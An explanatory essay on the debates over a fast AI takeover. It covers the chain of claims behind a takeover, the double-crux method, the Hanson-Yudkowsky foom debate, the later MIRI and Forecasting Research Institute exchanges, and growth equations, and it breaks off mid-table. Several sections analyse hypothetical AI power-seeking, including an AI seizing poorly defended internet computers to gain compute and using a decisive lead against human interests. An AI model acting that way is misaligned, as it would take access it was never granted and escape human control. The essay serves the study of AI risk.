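# Debates that tried to find the central disagreement about a fast AI takeover

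## The premises of a fast takeover and the debates about them

A fast AI takeover is a hypothetical scenario in which an AI system improves rapidly, gains overwhelming power and uses it against human interests before people can respond. The period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it is called takeoff, and forecasts of its length differ enormously. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work full-time on the dangers of advanced AI, uses "foom" or "hard takeoff" to mean an abrupt takeoff that the AI drives by improving itself, and he thinks something like this is likely. Many people who know his arguments well disagree, and since 2008 the two camps have held several long exchanges to find the premise they disagree on.

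### Five claims in a chain

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces the idea behind a fast takeover to the mathematician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at every such activity could therefore design a better machine, and Good called what would follow an "intelligence explosion". The step can repeat, with one AI building a second, which builds a third. Writers now call this recursive self-improvement, whether the AI rewrites its own files or builds an entirely new system. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines an explosion as requiring each round to go faster and better than the one before, so that capabilities grow exponentially.

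A fast AI takeover requires more than a machine that improves itself. The full scenario depends on five claims, each of which assumes the ones above it.

1. Self-improvement accelerates. Each improvement makes the AI better at finding the next, quickly enough to outrun the growing difficulty of the problems that remain. If this is false, AI still gets better, but at a pace people can follow.
2. One system pulls ahead. A single project or system races past the rest of the AI sector, a claim that goes by the name of locality. If it is false, many AI systems improve more or less together and none of them dwarfs the others.
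3. The system's goals are harmful. What it pursues conflicts with human interests, whether or not its makers intended that.
4. Its lead becomes control. Superior ability gives the system a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else. If this is false, the system may outthink every scientist alive and still depend on people for its electricity.
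5. Nobody stops it in time. Developers and governments fail to notice what is happening, or they notice and fail to act.

People who expect a fast takeoff now describe the acceleration in some detail. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* sets out one version, in which AI first becomes good enough at programming and AI research to automate its own development. Within a few months it produces artificial training data and practice environments for its successors, and finds a learning algorithm as efficient as human learning. It can then learn new fields with only a little human data or real-world testing to check the results. It reaches superhuman ability within months and can transform the world less than a year after it began to automate its own improvement. Nearly all of this detail concerns the first claim. The account stops when the AI becomes transformative,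 so a reader could accept every step and still have no opinion on whether the AI would want to take control, or could.

### One large disagreement or five small ones

Suppose Ana and Ben each estimate the probability that all five claims hold. They give each claim a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiply the five numbers. Ana gives every claim 90%, so her result is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Ben's result is 8%, and the table shows two ways he could have reached it.

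| Claim | Ana | Ben, if he doubts one claim | Ben, if he doubts every claim a little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement accelerates | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| One system pulls ahead | 90% | 12% | 60% |
| Its goals are harmful | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Its lead becomes control | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Nobody stops it in time | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| All five | 59% | 8% | 8% |

The totals alone don't show whether Ben doubts one claim strongly or has milder doubts about all of them, and the difference determines what Ana should discuss with him. If he doubts only that one system would pull ahead, discussing that claim could settle nearly all of their disagreement, because accepting her 90% would raise his total from 8% to 59%. If his doubts are spread out, the same change would raise his total only to 12%. In that case he thinks each claim is more likely than not, and Ana could talk with him for months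 without hearing anything that sounded like a serious objection.

The table simplifies real disagreements. Someone may expect a catastrophe by a route that skips one of the links, such as many AI systems acting together, and the product of the five numbers doesn't include that route. Five modest doubts can also have one source. For example, a person who distrusts all long arguments about the future will lower all five numbers, and the discussion with that person should be about the distrust.

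### Cruxes and double cruxes

Participants in these debates use the word "crux" for the kind of claim Ana is looking for, one that would change a person's mind about the main question if they changed their mind about the claim. A double crux is a claim that one person believes and the other denies, where either would switch sides on the main question if they changed their mind about the claim.

All five claims are cruxes for Ana, since the argument fails if any one of them is false. If Ben doubts only locality, then locality is a double crux, because proof of it would convince him. If he doubts all five claims a little, he has no crux, since even certainty about locality would leave his credence in the conclusion at 13%.

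The double-crux method comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques at workshops. Duncan Sabien described it on the discussion forum LessWrong in January 2017. His post, *Double Crux* (Sabien, 2017), names Julia Galef, Kenzi Amodei, Andrew Critch, Eli Tyre and Anna Salamon among the people who had experimented with it. Its running example is a disagreement over whether middle-school pupils should wear uniforms. One party believes that uniforms blur class distinctions, because rich and poor pupils can no longer judge one another by their clothes, and the other disagrees. If the supporter would drop uniforms on learning that they have no such effect, and the opponent would accept them on learning that they do, the two have a double crux. They agree on what would settle the matter, and a researcher could measure it.

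The method has five steps. First, two people find a disagreement, which can be a contradiction or a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%. Second, they make it concrete by defining their terms, choosing specific test cases and, where possible, asking what someone should do instead of what is true. Third, they look for double cruxes. Each person lists their cruxes alone, then they compare lists and continue the search together by saying what evidence would make them give up a view. Fourth, they check a candidate by imagining it resolved each way and noticing whether their opinion on the main question changes. Fifth, they repeat the process on the crux itself, which often depends on a deeper one.

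Sabien anticipated cases like the second Ben's. If neither party can find a single crux, and each has about eight partial ones, any five of which would be enough, he advises them to say so and carry on in whatever way seems best. In the version of the technique for CFAR's handbook, he describes it as preliminary and notes that it has not yet been formally studied.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) uses an ensemble of language models, rather than the people who disagree, to break published arguments about AI risk into their premises and find the pair of opposing arguments where a disagreement starts.

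### The debates

The first of the long exchanges took place in late 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, where Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky, of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), were co-bloggers. Mostly taking turns, they debated whether generally intelligent AIs would be able to improve their own capabilities very quickly. Hanson began on 12 November with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools that improve one another, keep the results to itself, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Carl Shulman contributed two guest posts on brain emulations, which are working copies of human brains in software, and James Miller contributed one titled "Billion Dollar Bots". MIRI later collected the posts in a book,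 Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Both men were already looking for the source of their disagreement before the double-crux method existed, as late chapter titles such as "True Sources of Disagreement" and "What Core Argument?" show.

Yudkowsky and Hanson met again on stage on 29 June 2011, at a private event of the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion, which Hanson stated from memory, was that, compared with the industrial and farming revolutions, "intelligence-explosion first movers will soon dominate a larger fraction ..." Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against, and the audience voted before and after the debate. Hanson's (2011) blog post about the event, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, gives a slightly stronger wording, in which the first movers "will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world".

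The motion assumes an intelligence explosion and concerns only how much of the world the people or machines that start it would end up with, compared with the first farmers and the first industrial regions. It doesn't address the AI's goals. Yudkowsky described the winning side as "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team of programmers, much like existing teams, finds a few deep insights, works on them out of sight and produces an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Hanson agreed that this was the event in dispute and said the key question was whether the explosion would be local.

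Ten years later, MIRI arranged a series of text-chat conversations, held from September to November 2021, and deliberately published the logs raw. MIRI lists Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares on one side of most of them. Researchers from other organisations were on the other side, chiefly Richard Ngo of OpenAI and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI forecasts at the foundation Open Philanthropy, also took part, as did Rohin Shah of DeepMind, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Shulman again. Soares moderated the conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky. Rob Bensinger edited and posted the series, according to his *2021 MIRI Conversations*.

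The chats covered several questions. Ngo and Yudkowsky began with how hard it would be to align a very capable AI, meaning to make it pursue what its developers intend. They had in mind an AI strong enough for a "pivotal act", an action that prevents any later AI system from destroying the world. Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed the speed of takeoff, starting from a 2018 article by Christiano. Christiano held that existing methods would scale up steadily and predictably over decades, while Yudkowsky expected a surprise followed by very rapid progress. The participants also strayed far from both subjects to discuss the evolution of human intelligence and how to forecast technology in general.

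The most controlled attempt was an adversarial collaboration, a study that people with opposed views design or carry out together to find what divides them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term, according to *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people predict events, ran the study in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes two groups of eleven. The sceptics were nine superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and two specialists in the field. The organisers recruited the concerned group, all specialists, through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism movement, a community that tries to work out how to do the most good. Over eight weeks the participants read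 background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median time spent was 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 hours for the concerned group.

The two groups had to look for cruxes, here meaning questions whose answers would, on average, most change each group's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting loss). Usually, these were questions that would be answered by 2030. Such a catastrophe would not have to involve a fast takeover, since one in 2090 after decades of gradual change would also count. The two groups ended nearly as far apart as they had started. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

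More such exchanges have followed. In July 2025, people from two camps met for a two-day workshop to look for near-term points of strong disagreement, as Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) report in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. One camp had written *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid takeoff, and the other an essay predicting that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* lists three one-on-one debates between members of the two camps: Daniel Kokotajlo against Sayash Kapoor, Kokotajlo against Arvind Narayanan, and Eli Lifland against Kapoor. In September 2026 the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam published a sceptical post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). By November the dispute also involved the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, the evaluation group METR and the podcaster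 Dwarkesh Patel, as Smith (2026) summarises in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. At an October 2026 event where the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI divided attendees into working groups, recursive self-improvement was arguably the main topic, according to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic who took part.

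## Whether one project would pull far ahead of the rest

On 7 December 2008, as he began to wind up the blog debate, Hanson wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality" (Hanson and Yudkowsky), meaning the claim that one system would pull far ahead of all the others. In Hanson's paraphrase of Yudkowsky, a single AI grows within a few weeks from weak and unnoticed to strong enough to take over the world, and it does so "via largely internal means" (Hanson's italics). An AI that grows mainly by its own efforts has no suppliers or partners who grow along with it.

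### Fast for everyone, or fast for one

Hanson expected economic growth to speed up greatly, but he doubted that one small system would do most of the growing. In 2008 he guessed that after the next great speed-up in history, the world economy would double every week to month. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, by one of his critics, quotes a later version of the forecast, in which the economy enters a transition of about a decade at some point in the next few centuries. After that, it may double every few months or faster, compared with about every fifteen years now.

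A takeoff is local, with one project pulling far ahead, only if that project grows faster than the others. Suppose a project accounts for a thousandth of the AI sector's output. If every project doubles its output each month, the sector grows about 4,000-fold in a year, but the project's share stays the same. If the project doubles its output every week while the others double theirs every month, it matches all of them combined in about 13 weeks.

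Speed has some bearing on whether one project pulls far ahead, because innovations leak from one team to another and a faster jump leaves less time for leaks. An audience member at the 2011 debate asked whether a quick jump, from a tenth of human effectiveness to ten times human effectiveness, would make such a local outcome more likely. Yudkowsky thought so. Hanson first asked what the rest of the world would be doing in the meantime, since a year is a long time in an economy that doubles every month. He then agreed that a faster jump is more likely to be local if all other speeds stay the same.

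Yudkowsky was more flexible about the speed of a takeoff than about whether it would be local, with one project pulling far ahead of the rest. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his definition of a "fast" increase as one that takes weeks or hours, not years or decades. Elsewhere in the debate he wrote that a two-year takeoff would still be enough for his argument. Hanson objected that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that he still meant a local takeoff, and that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

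### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson had designed his opening example, the imaginary company UberTool, to test this claim. People use some tools to improve others, sometimes in a circle where A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. When the circle is short and each link in it is strong, all the tools improve together quickly. Hanson called this a storm of mutual improvement and thought that such storms usually ended soon. By his count, no more than three in human history were large and long enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. An investor in UberTool would be betting that its storm would be as large and long as those, and that nobody outside the company would share in it.

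He suggested that the nearest thing to a real UberTool was the team led by Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would rapidly improve one another. Six years later his team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Few people had understood so early what computers could do, and Engelbart had a skilled team working on his plan for years. But the team had displaced almost nobody by the time he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and it broke up.

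Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community that builds and uses the tools. He asked why a small group of AI minds should succeed where Engelbart's team had failed.

Yudkowsky's answer was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for it or changes its structure. Engelbart's tools helped people write and share documents but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI could produce a better version of itself. This distinguishes an AI project from an office full of programmers, but not from other AI projects, since they could all have this ability. Recursivity can produce a lasting lead only if the leader's improvements feed back into its own work faster than its rivals can copy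 them.

Hanson had already listed the conditions that affect such a race, using makers of lawnmowers and mobile phones as examples. The table gives the main conditions.

| The best firm leads by more when | The best firm leads by less when |
|---|---|
| competitors have very unequal resources | firms need supplies from one another, so that a winner's suppliers also gain |
| past wins help a firm to win again | information leaks and rivals copy the best design |
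| quality depends on a few crucial choices | shared standards make leaked information easier to use |
| a firm can seize a resource for much less than it is worth | competition law prevents a few firms from winning too much |
| legal barriers prevent firms from sharing | firms can survive by serving different niches |

Yudkowsky accepted every factor and added several, among them large differences in how the competitors are designed, but he and Hanson disagreed about which conditions would hold. Hanson saw a historical trend towards narrower leads. The first successful form of life seems to have eliminated every other, but Hanson said in 2011 that about half of the spread of farming came from neighbours copying the first farmers and interbreeding with them. Edinburgh gained something from being an early centre of the Industrial Revolution, but it didn't take over the world. Hanson attributed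 the trend mainly to information becoming harder to keep in one place.

### Architecture and content

By December 2008 Hanson had reduced locality to one row of that table, the question of how much an AI's quality depends on a few crucial choices. He divided a system's features into content, the small modular ones, and architecture, the most important and least modular ones. In a chess program, a library of opening moves is content, because a programmer can add an opening without changing anything else. The method the program uses to search for and compare moves is architecture.

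If AIs improve mainly by gathering content, projects that share have an advantage, because developers who follow common standards can use each other's additions, while a project that works in secret has only its own. The whole sector might grow very quickly, but Hanson found it hard to imagine one project getting far ahead of the others. A secretive project has a better chance if a change to the architecture, or basic design, can make a system better at everything. A single team could then discover such a change, tell nobody, and use the improved system to find the next one.

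Hanson asked how powerful architecture is, and how many architectural insights a project could find in a given time. He imagined a series of twenty deep insights, each of which doubles a system's effectiveness and so gives the project just enough help to find the next. Together they would make the system about a million (2²⁰) times as effective, which Hanson thought was "nowhere near enough".

A millionfold gain would be too small for a takeover by Hanson's measure, which was total capacity, as one would measure an economy. In a later comment he reasoned that the world contains about ten billion people, so an AI able to take it over must have roughly ten billion times the capacity of one person. That requires about 33 doublings if the AI starts at the human level, and 43 if it starts with a thousandth of human capacity. For twenty insights to take an AI from one person's capacity to the whole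 world's, each would have to make it more than three times as effective.

Yudkowsky didn't accept that minds add up in this way. He said on stage in 2011 that six billion humans are not six billion times as smart as one human. A chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of a human's, yet four chimpanzees can't compete with one person. If so, an AI could outdo ten billion people without being ten billion times as capable as any of them. In 2008 he had roughly estimated that an AI would improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold from the critical point in its development to its mastery of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Hanson had dismissed a millionfold improvement, or about twenty doublings, as far too small, but it would have been plenty by Yudkowsky's measure, so part of their disagreement about architecture was about how to measure a mind.

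Yudkowsky thought that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture is mostly deep insights. He saw intelligence as the ability to learn many things rather than knowledge of them. His standard example of a deep insight was the Bayesian network, a mathematical way of representing how some events depend on others. A mind that knows to look for causes can apply that knowledge to diseases, engines or prices. He also expected a well-designed mind to need less data than a human does. A few programmers could teach it at first, and it would learn the rest from a huge pool of electronic data. On this view, the AI doesn't need Hanson's large community to produce its content, because it can absorb what people have already produced.

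On stage, Yudkowsky estimated that about ten major insights into intelligence were still missing. "Definitely not one. Not a thousand. Probably not a hundred either," he said. He based the number on a comparison of what cognitive scientists seemed to understand with what they didn't, and he admitted that this kind of judgement was hard to quantify.

He argued that large improvements were possible because evolution is a slow and clumsy designer that left the human brain full of visible flaws. Hanson agreed that this suggested substantial room for better architecture, but said it didn't show how much architecture contributes compared with content, or how easily anyone could find a long series of improvements. A person can notice a flaw in a car, such as a bumper that is too heavy, without knowing how to make a car.

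### The arguments of 2011

A few days after the Jane Street debate, Hanson wrote a summary that stated the issue more exactly: how large and powerful are the undiscovered insights into thinking in general, as distinct from insights into particular subjects? He excluded the advantages that computer chips and self-modifying code have over brains, because every AI team would have them. This rules out a comparison Yudkowsky had made on stage between a laptop that runs at two billion cycles a second and a brain that runs at about two hundred. The comparison supports the view that AIs will outdo people, but it doesn't bear directly on whether one AI will outdo the others.

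Hanson attributed six reasons to Yudkowsky for believing that powerful architectural insights remain undiscovered, and answered each.

| Yudkowsky's reason, as Hanson summarised it | Hanson's reply |
|---|---|
| People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, the pattern behind IQ. | Clever people may tend to marry each other, some skills may support others, or brains may differ in some general chemical resource. There is little reason to think that people with high IQs have a different architecture. |
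| People make many systematic mistakes in reasoning. | Every mind has to trade accuracy against speed and cost, and the mistakes may do little harm in real decisions. Cheaper computing will make minds more reliable without any new architecture. |
| Humans completely dominated chimpanzees. | Humans accumulated knowledge through culture, with the help of language and free hands. Chimpanzees couldn't copy humans or complement them well enough to share the gains. |
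| Chimpanzees can't function as scientists. | Neither can people with low IQs. Chimpanzees can't do even simple jobs in human society because, like most animals, they refuse to take orders. |
| The invention of science allowed progress in many different fields. | Science needed enough people in communication with one another. It needed no change in the brain. |
| Researchers trying to build general AI concentrate on architecture and share little content. | They are a small group, and what they choose to study doesn't show that it works. Most AI researchers collect and implement small insights. |

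The argument depended mainly on a comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky argued on stage that the two species have almost the same brain areas, and that five million years is too short for evolution to build much complex new machinery. He concluded that a small change to the design had been enough to put humans far ahead. Hanson thought the change had let humans accumulate culture, a gain they could make only once, and asked how many more changes of that kind remained to be found. Yudkowsky brought up Kanzi, an ape raised among humans, who learned an impressive amount but didn't become a scientist. Kanzi is a problem for Hanson's account because he had access to human culture and seemed willing to learn. His case suggests that a brain must be above some threshold to use culture, but this doesn't imply that there are further thresholds above the human level.

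Hanson also concedes more than he seems to in his reply about IQ. If some people are better at nearly everything because their brains have more of a general resource, then mental ability can improve in nearly every area without more specialised content. An AI developer might find a similar resource and add more of it. This would count against the view that a mind is a mass of separate skills, but it would support locality only if rivals couldn't get the resource too.

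Hanson then gave five reasons for thinking that powerful architectural insights are rare. Research on innovation finds that most value comes from many small improvements, and that useful innovations of wide scope are rare and usually need many smaller ones to support them. Intelligence has about the widest scope there is, because it covers nearly all mental tasks. He also argued from the great transitions of the past, starting with whatever first set humans apart, which didn't immediately let them support a larger population but made that ability grow faster. The same was true of farming and industry, so he concluded that all three changes had worked mainly by helping innovations to spread.

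His other three reasons came from AI research. Older researchers told him that supposedly new architectures nearly always rearranged old ideas. Most successes came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale, and recent ones, such as IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, came from combining many small contributions. The last reason was based on Eurisko, a self-modifying program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. Yudkowsky admired its architecture, but its growth slowed and stopped, and Lenat decided that it had known too little. He then built Cyc, a huge store of common-sense knowledge. Hanson acknowledged that Cyc still didn't learn quickly and might need more content or a different format. Yudkowsky took Cyc as evidence against Hanson's view, since Lenat had given it a great deal of knowledge and no takeoff had followed.

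Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement about the nature of intelligence was clearest when Hanson compared it to New York. He said nobody can point to what makes the city good, because its quality consists of thousands of little things. A planner could build a better city in the desert, with roads and pipes in the right places, and few people would move there. Yudkowsky said intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a design and a function. When Hanson said that teams get far ahead only in narrow technologies, Yudkowsky replied that intelligence was one such technology. Hanson considered it "a name for this vast range of things we all care about".

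They also disagreed about whether a team could keep its discoveries secret. Hanson said firms in every industry leak secrets, and companies move to places like Silicon Valley knowing they will lose some and pick up others. If two teams each have thirty insights the other lacks, neither gets far ahead. Yudkowsky pointed to the US National Security Agency as an organisation that does keep its secrets, and he knew of no group of leading firms that swapped discoveries only among themselves. He also cited an analysis by Shulman, in which a company whose brain emulations ran 10% faster than anyone else's would soon control the whole market. He then mentioned evidence against it, a study which found that some factories were five times as productive as others, and that the less efficient ones took ten years to go out of business.

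Hanson did describe one route to a local takeoff that he found plausible. A brain emulation doesn't work at all until it is right, and then it works as well as a person. If computing were already cheap when a team crossed that threshold, the team could run many fast copies at once and might gain a dangerous lead. He thought it more likely that computing would still be expensive then. His concession shows that a sharp threshold in ability, crossed by one team before the others, would change his mind about locality in general.

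### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

The first large test came from the board game Go. When an early version of DeepMind's program AlphaGo succeeded, Yudkowsky said it confirmed his side of the debate. Hanson replied in *How Different AGI Software* that a Go program is like a firm's product, while an AI with near-human competence at almost every mental task that matters to an economy would be more like a nation. He argued that a firm can do well with a small, secretive team, and that a single innovation can transform one of its products. A nation contains so many activities that no single innovation changes it much, and it would suffer badly if it closed its borders to outside ideas.

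He also said he could be persuaded if someone collected a formal dataset of software projects and showed that some kind of AI program produces larger and more general innovations than other software does. One or two impressive programs wouldn't be enough. With such a dataset, one could estimate the chance that a single small team would end up with most of the value of general AI.

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a stronger version of its Go program. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, stressed how little the program needed. It used no handcrafted features and no records of human games, and it had one neural network where earlier versions had two. Running on four of Google's specialised chips, it surpassed human players after three days of playing against itself. DeepMind had done better by discarding all the knowledge of Go that people had accumulated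 over centuries. Yudkowsky recalled saying in 2008 that "human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap", and he thought Go had proved him right.

Yudkowsky also saw support for locality in DeepMind's Go results. On Hanson's view, a single laboratory shouldn't get far ahead because it needs components from many other companies, but DeepMind had needed very few. In about two years, and without any recursive self-improvement, computers had gone from never coming close to beating a professional Go player to far surpassing human players. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

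Hanson replied that programmers had always had a few simple tools that were superhuman at many specific tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. People had still solved most problems with complicated combinations of tools, and he expected a system as broad in its abilities as the world economy to be complicated too. He thought the best evidence for how complicated it would be was the complexity of the broadest systems available, such as the human brain.

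AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a simple architecture can replace a large body of human content when a program can generate its own practice. Yudkowsky agreed that Go has this special advantage, because it is a closed system. AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence for locality. Yudkowsky suggested that other organisations might be unable to build the same program because Google had chips that weren't generally available and DeepMind was unusually skilled at applying existing ideas. Neither advantage is a secret architectural insight, and both fit better under the first condition in Hanson's table, that leads are wider when competitors have unequal resources.

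### Simple designs and enormous data

The success of large neural networks was a broader test than Go. In a later post, *Foom Update*, Hanson acknowledged that developers had used relatively simple architectures and basic algorithms, with very large datasets, to get impressive performance on an impressively wide range of tasks. At the time, these systems were still far from replacing people in any substantial share of their work. Yudkowsky was surprised by how little architectural complexity systems needed to generalise, and by how fast they improved with more computing power.

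This counted against the version of Hanson's view in which intelligence requires a great many specially built parts. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that Hanson's position implied deep learning couldn't work, and points to his admiration for Cyc. The commenter quotes Hanson's report of Lenat's lesson that "architecture is overrated" and that AIs learn slowly because they know so little. The claim about architecture has held up better than Cyc has. The new systems did need an enormous amount of content, but they learned it from raw data, and nobody had to assemble it from modules traded between companies.

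Two of Hanson's other expectations closely describe large models. He said in 2011 that progress comes mostly from running old methods on better hardware, and he cited the success of "mass data" over elegant theories. Yudkowsky was right that a general learning method could cover many subjects, and that an AI could get much of its knowledge by downloading it from the internet. The small team he imagined in a basement, with a few deep insights and modest needs, fits these models less well, because a project that depends on large amounts of data and computing power is expensive and therefore harder to hide.

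Comparisons between designs also give little support to the idea that one architectural secret would give a project a large lead. Most large language models use a type of neural network called the transformer. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1*, a later defence of the brain-in-a-box scenario, says that several other architectures now match the transformer but none substantially exceeds it. If different designs perform about equally well, performance probably depends more on data and computing power, which any sufficiently rich company can buy. A single comment is weak evidence, and there could still be a much better design that nobody has tried.

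Expensive training could still produce locality, though of a different kind from the one the two men debated. A company might pull ahead by outspending its rivals while using much the same architecture. Only a few organisations can afford to compete, and those that succeed can use the money they make to buy the next round of chips. Hanson himself lists unequal resources and cumulative advantage among the factors that widen the leader's margin.

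The gaps between leading developers test Hanson's view more directly than Yudkowsky's. Hanson expects leaks and sharing to keep the gaps small throughout, so a large and lasting lead across many kinds of work would be strong evidence against his view. Yudkowsky expects the decisive lead to open after an AI can sustain its own improvement, so close competition before then is compatible with his view. Their predictions differ once AI systems do most of the work of AI research. Hanson's view implies that rivals will still catch up about as quickly as before, while Yudkowsky's implies that the leader's margin should widen with each round of improvement.

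## Whether self-improvement would outrun diminishing returns

A leader can keep widening its lead through self-improvement only if the improvements keep coming. Researchers usually make the easiest discoveries first, so each further gain takes more effort than the last. But an AI that improves itself also gets better at making discoveries. The first claim in the chain, that self-improvement accelerates, holds only if this second effect is stronger.

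### Searchers that never redesigned themselves

Yudkowsky's argument is about what he calls optimisation, the search for rare good designs among a vast number of possible ones. Evolution searches for organisms this way, and engineers search for machines. In his 2008 posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky, he distinguished the search process from the things it finds. A cat is immensely complicated, but the process that produced it is little more than mutation, recombination and reproduction, and cats don't improve that process. A few biological inventions, such as cells and sexual reproduction, did improve it, and each began a new epoch in the history of life.

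Human discovery has had a similar limit. One scientific result makes others easier to find, but people find all of them with the same kind of brain that the first farmers had. Writing and the scientific method helped people use that brain better without changing its structure. Yudkowsky concluded that progress had accelerated because discoveries led to more discoveries, while the people making them stayed much the same.

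An AI that understood its own design could improve its ability to find further improvements. Writing a chess program would leave its abilities as they were. But if it found a better way to store and retrieve memories, and its own memory used the old method, it could install the new one. It would then bring a better memory to every later task, including finding the next improvement.

Many programs that modify themselves soon stop improving. Yudkowsky's example was an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster and can also be run on its own code. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, it has time to find a few more savings on the second pass, which bring the total to 24%. The third pass brings it to 24.8%, and the total never exceeds 25%. Lenat's Eurisko could even modify the rules by which it modified its rules, but it also ran out of improvements.

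Yudkowsky compared these cases to a chain reaction in a pile of uranium. Physicists use k for the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. If k had been 0.9994, the count would have levelled off. Each gain from the compiler leads to another gain one-fifth as large, so its k is 0.2.

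He expected an early AI to be like the compiler, with programmers making most of the improvements. Extra hardware might then push it over the threshold. He imagined an AI that would need fifty years to make the changes it had already planned. If it took over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rented more, it might have ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if that made it only ten times as fast, the fifty years would shrink to five, and every later improvement to its code would apply to all the new machines. He expected another jump, the real foom, when the AI could do AI theory as well as the people who write the textbooks.

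Yudkowsky's evidence that returns would hold up came from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as the step before it, and the human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size. Evolution, a blind search under steady pressure, had apparently reached human intelligence without meeting sharply diminishing returns, and he saw no reason for them to begin just beyond it. He therefore thought self-improvement would either fizzle out or explode. A gradual takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

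### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky used personal finance to explain how strong the feedback has to be. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys a bond that pays $500 a year and spends the interest. His income rises only once. If he instead starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, his holdings grow by 4% every year. Self-improvement needs this second kind of feedback, in which each gain adds to the next.

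In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that better computers did much to speed up the chip industry's progress. Intel's engineers used computers to design chips, but he guessed that giving them machines from ten years in the future would only cut the doubling time for computing power from eighteen months to about seventeen. Robin Hanson pointed out that Jed Harris, a chip expert, seemed to disagree.

Yudkowsky then imagined that the engineers, and everyone else, were software running on the chips they designed. He called this "not the tiniest bit realistic" and less interesting than the real problem, because the engineers would think faster without becoming any smarter. But it gives a simple equation. Let y be the total research time that the engineers have experienced and s the speed of their chips. Suppose that chips improve exponentially with the time researchers spend on them. In convenient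 units,

s = e^y.

For engineers with ordinary brains, experienced time passes at the same rate as calendar time t, so s = e^t, the familiar exponential trend. Engineers who run on the chips experience s hours for every hour on the clock, so

dy/dt = s = e^y.

Rearranging gives e^(−y) dy = dt. Integrating both sides gives e^(−y) = C − t, where C is a constant that depends on the starting speed. Hence

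y = −ln(C − t) and s = 1/(C − t).

Both quantities become infinite when t reaches C. Here y is experienced research time and, because s = e^y, also the natural logarithm of chip speed. The speed itself follows ds/dt = s². This is far weaker feedback than the equation would imply if y were the speed, because the rate of improvement would then grow exponentially with speed.

The first doubling of chip speed takes eighteen months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months, the one after that takes four and a half, and infinitely many doublings take three years in total. If the engineers speed up continuously instead of in steps, the total is about 26 months. Yudkowsky noted that known physics doesn't allow infinite computation in finite time, and he doubted that any equation could predict how a real AI would develop. The result follows directly from his assumptions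 that research speed rises in proportion to chip speed and that nothing else limits it.

### What the exponent does

A more general equation leaves the strength of the feedback open:

dA/dt = cA^p.

In the equation dA/dt = cA^p, A is the level of the technology, c is a constant, and p measures how much a higher level speeds up further progress. When p is 1, doubling A doubles the yearly gain, so the percentage growth rate stays the same. When p is lower, the growth rate falls as the technology improves, and when p is higher, it rises. If A starts at 1 and p isn't 1, then after t years A = [1 + (1 − p)ct]^(1/(1 − p)).

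In the table, c is such that the first doubling always takes one year. Ten doublings make the technology about a thousand times better.

| p | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 23 years | 75 years |
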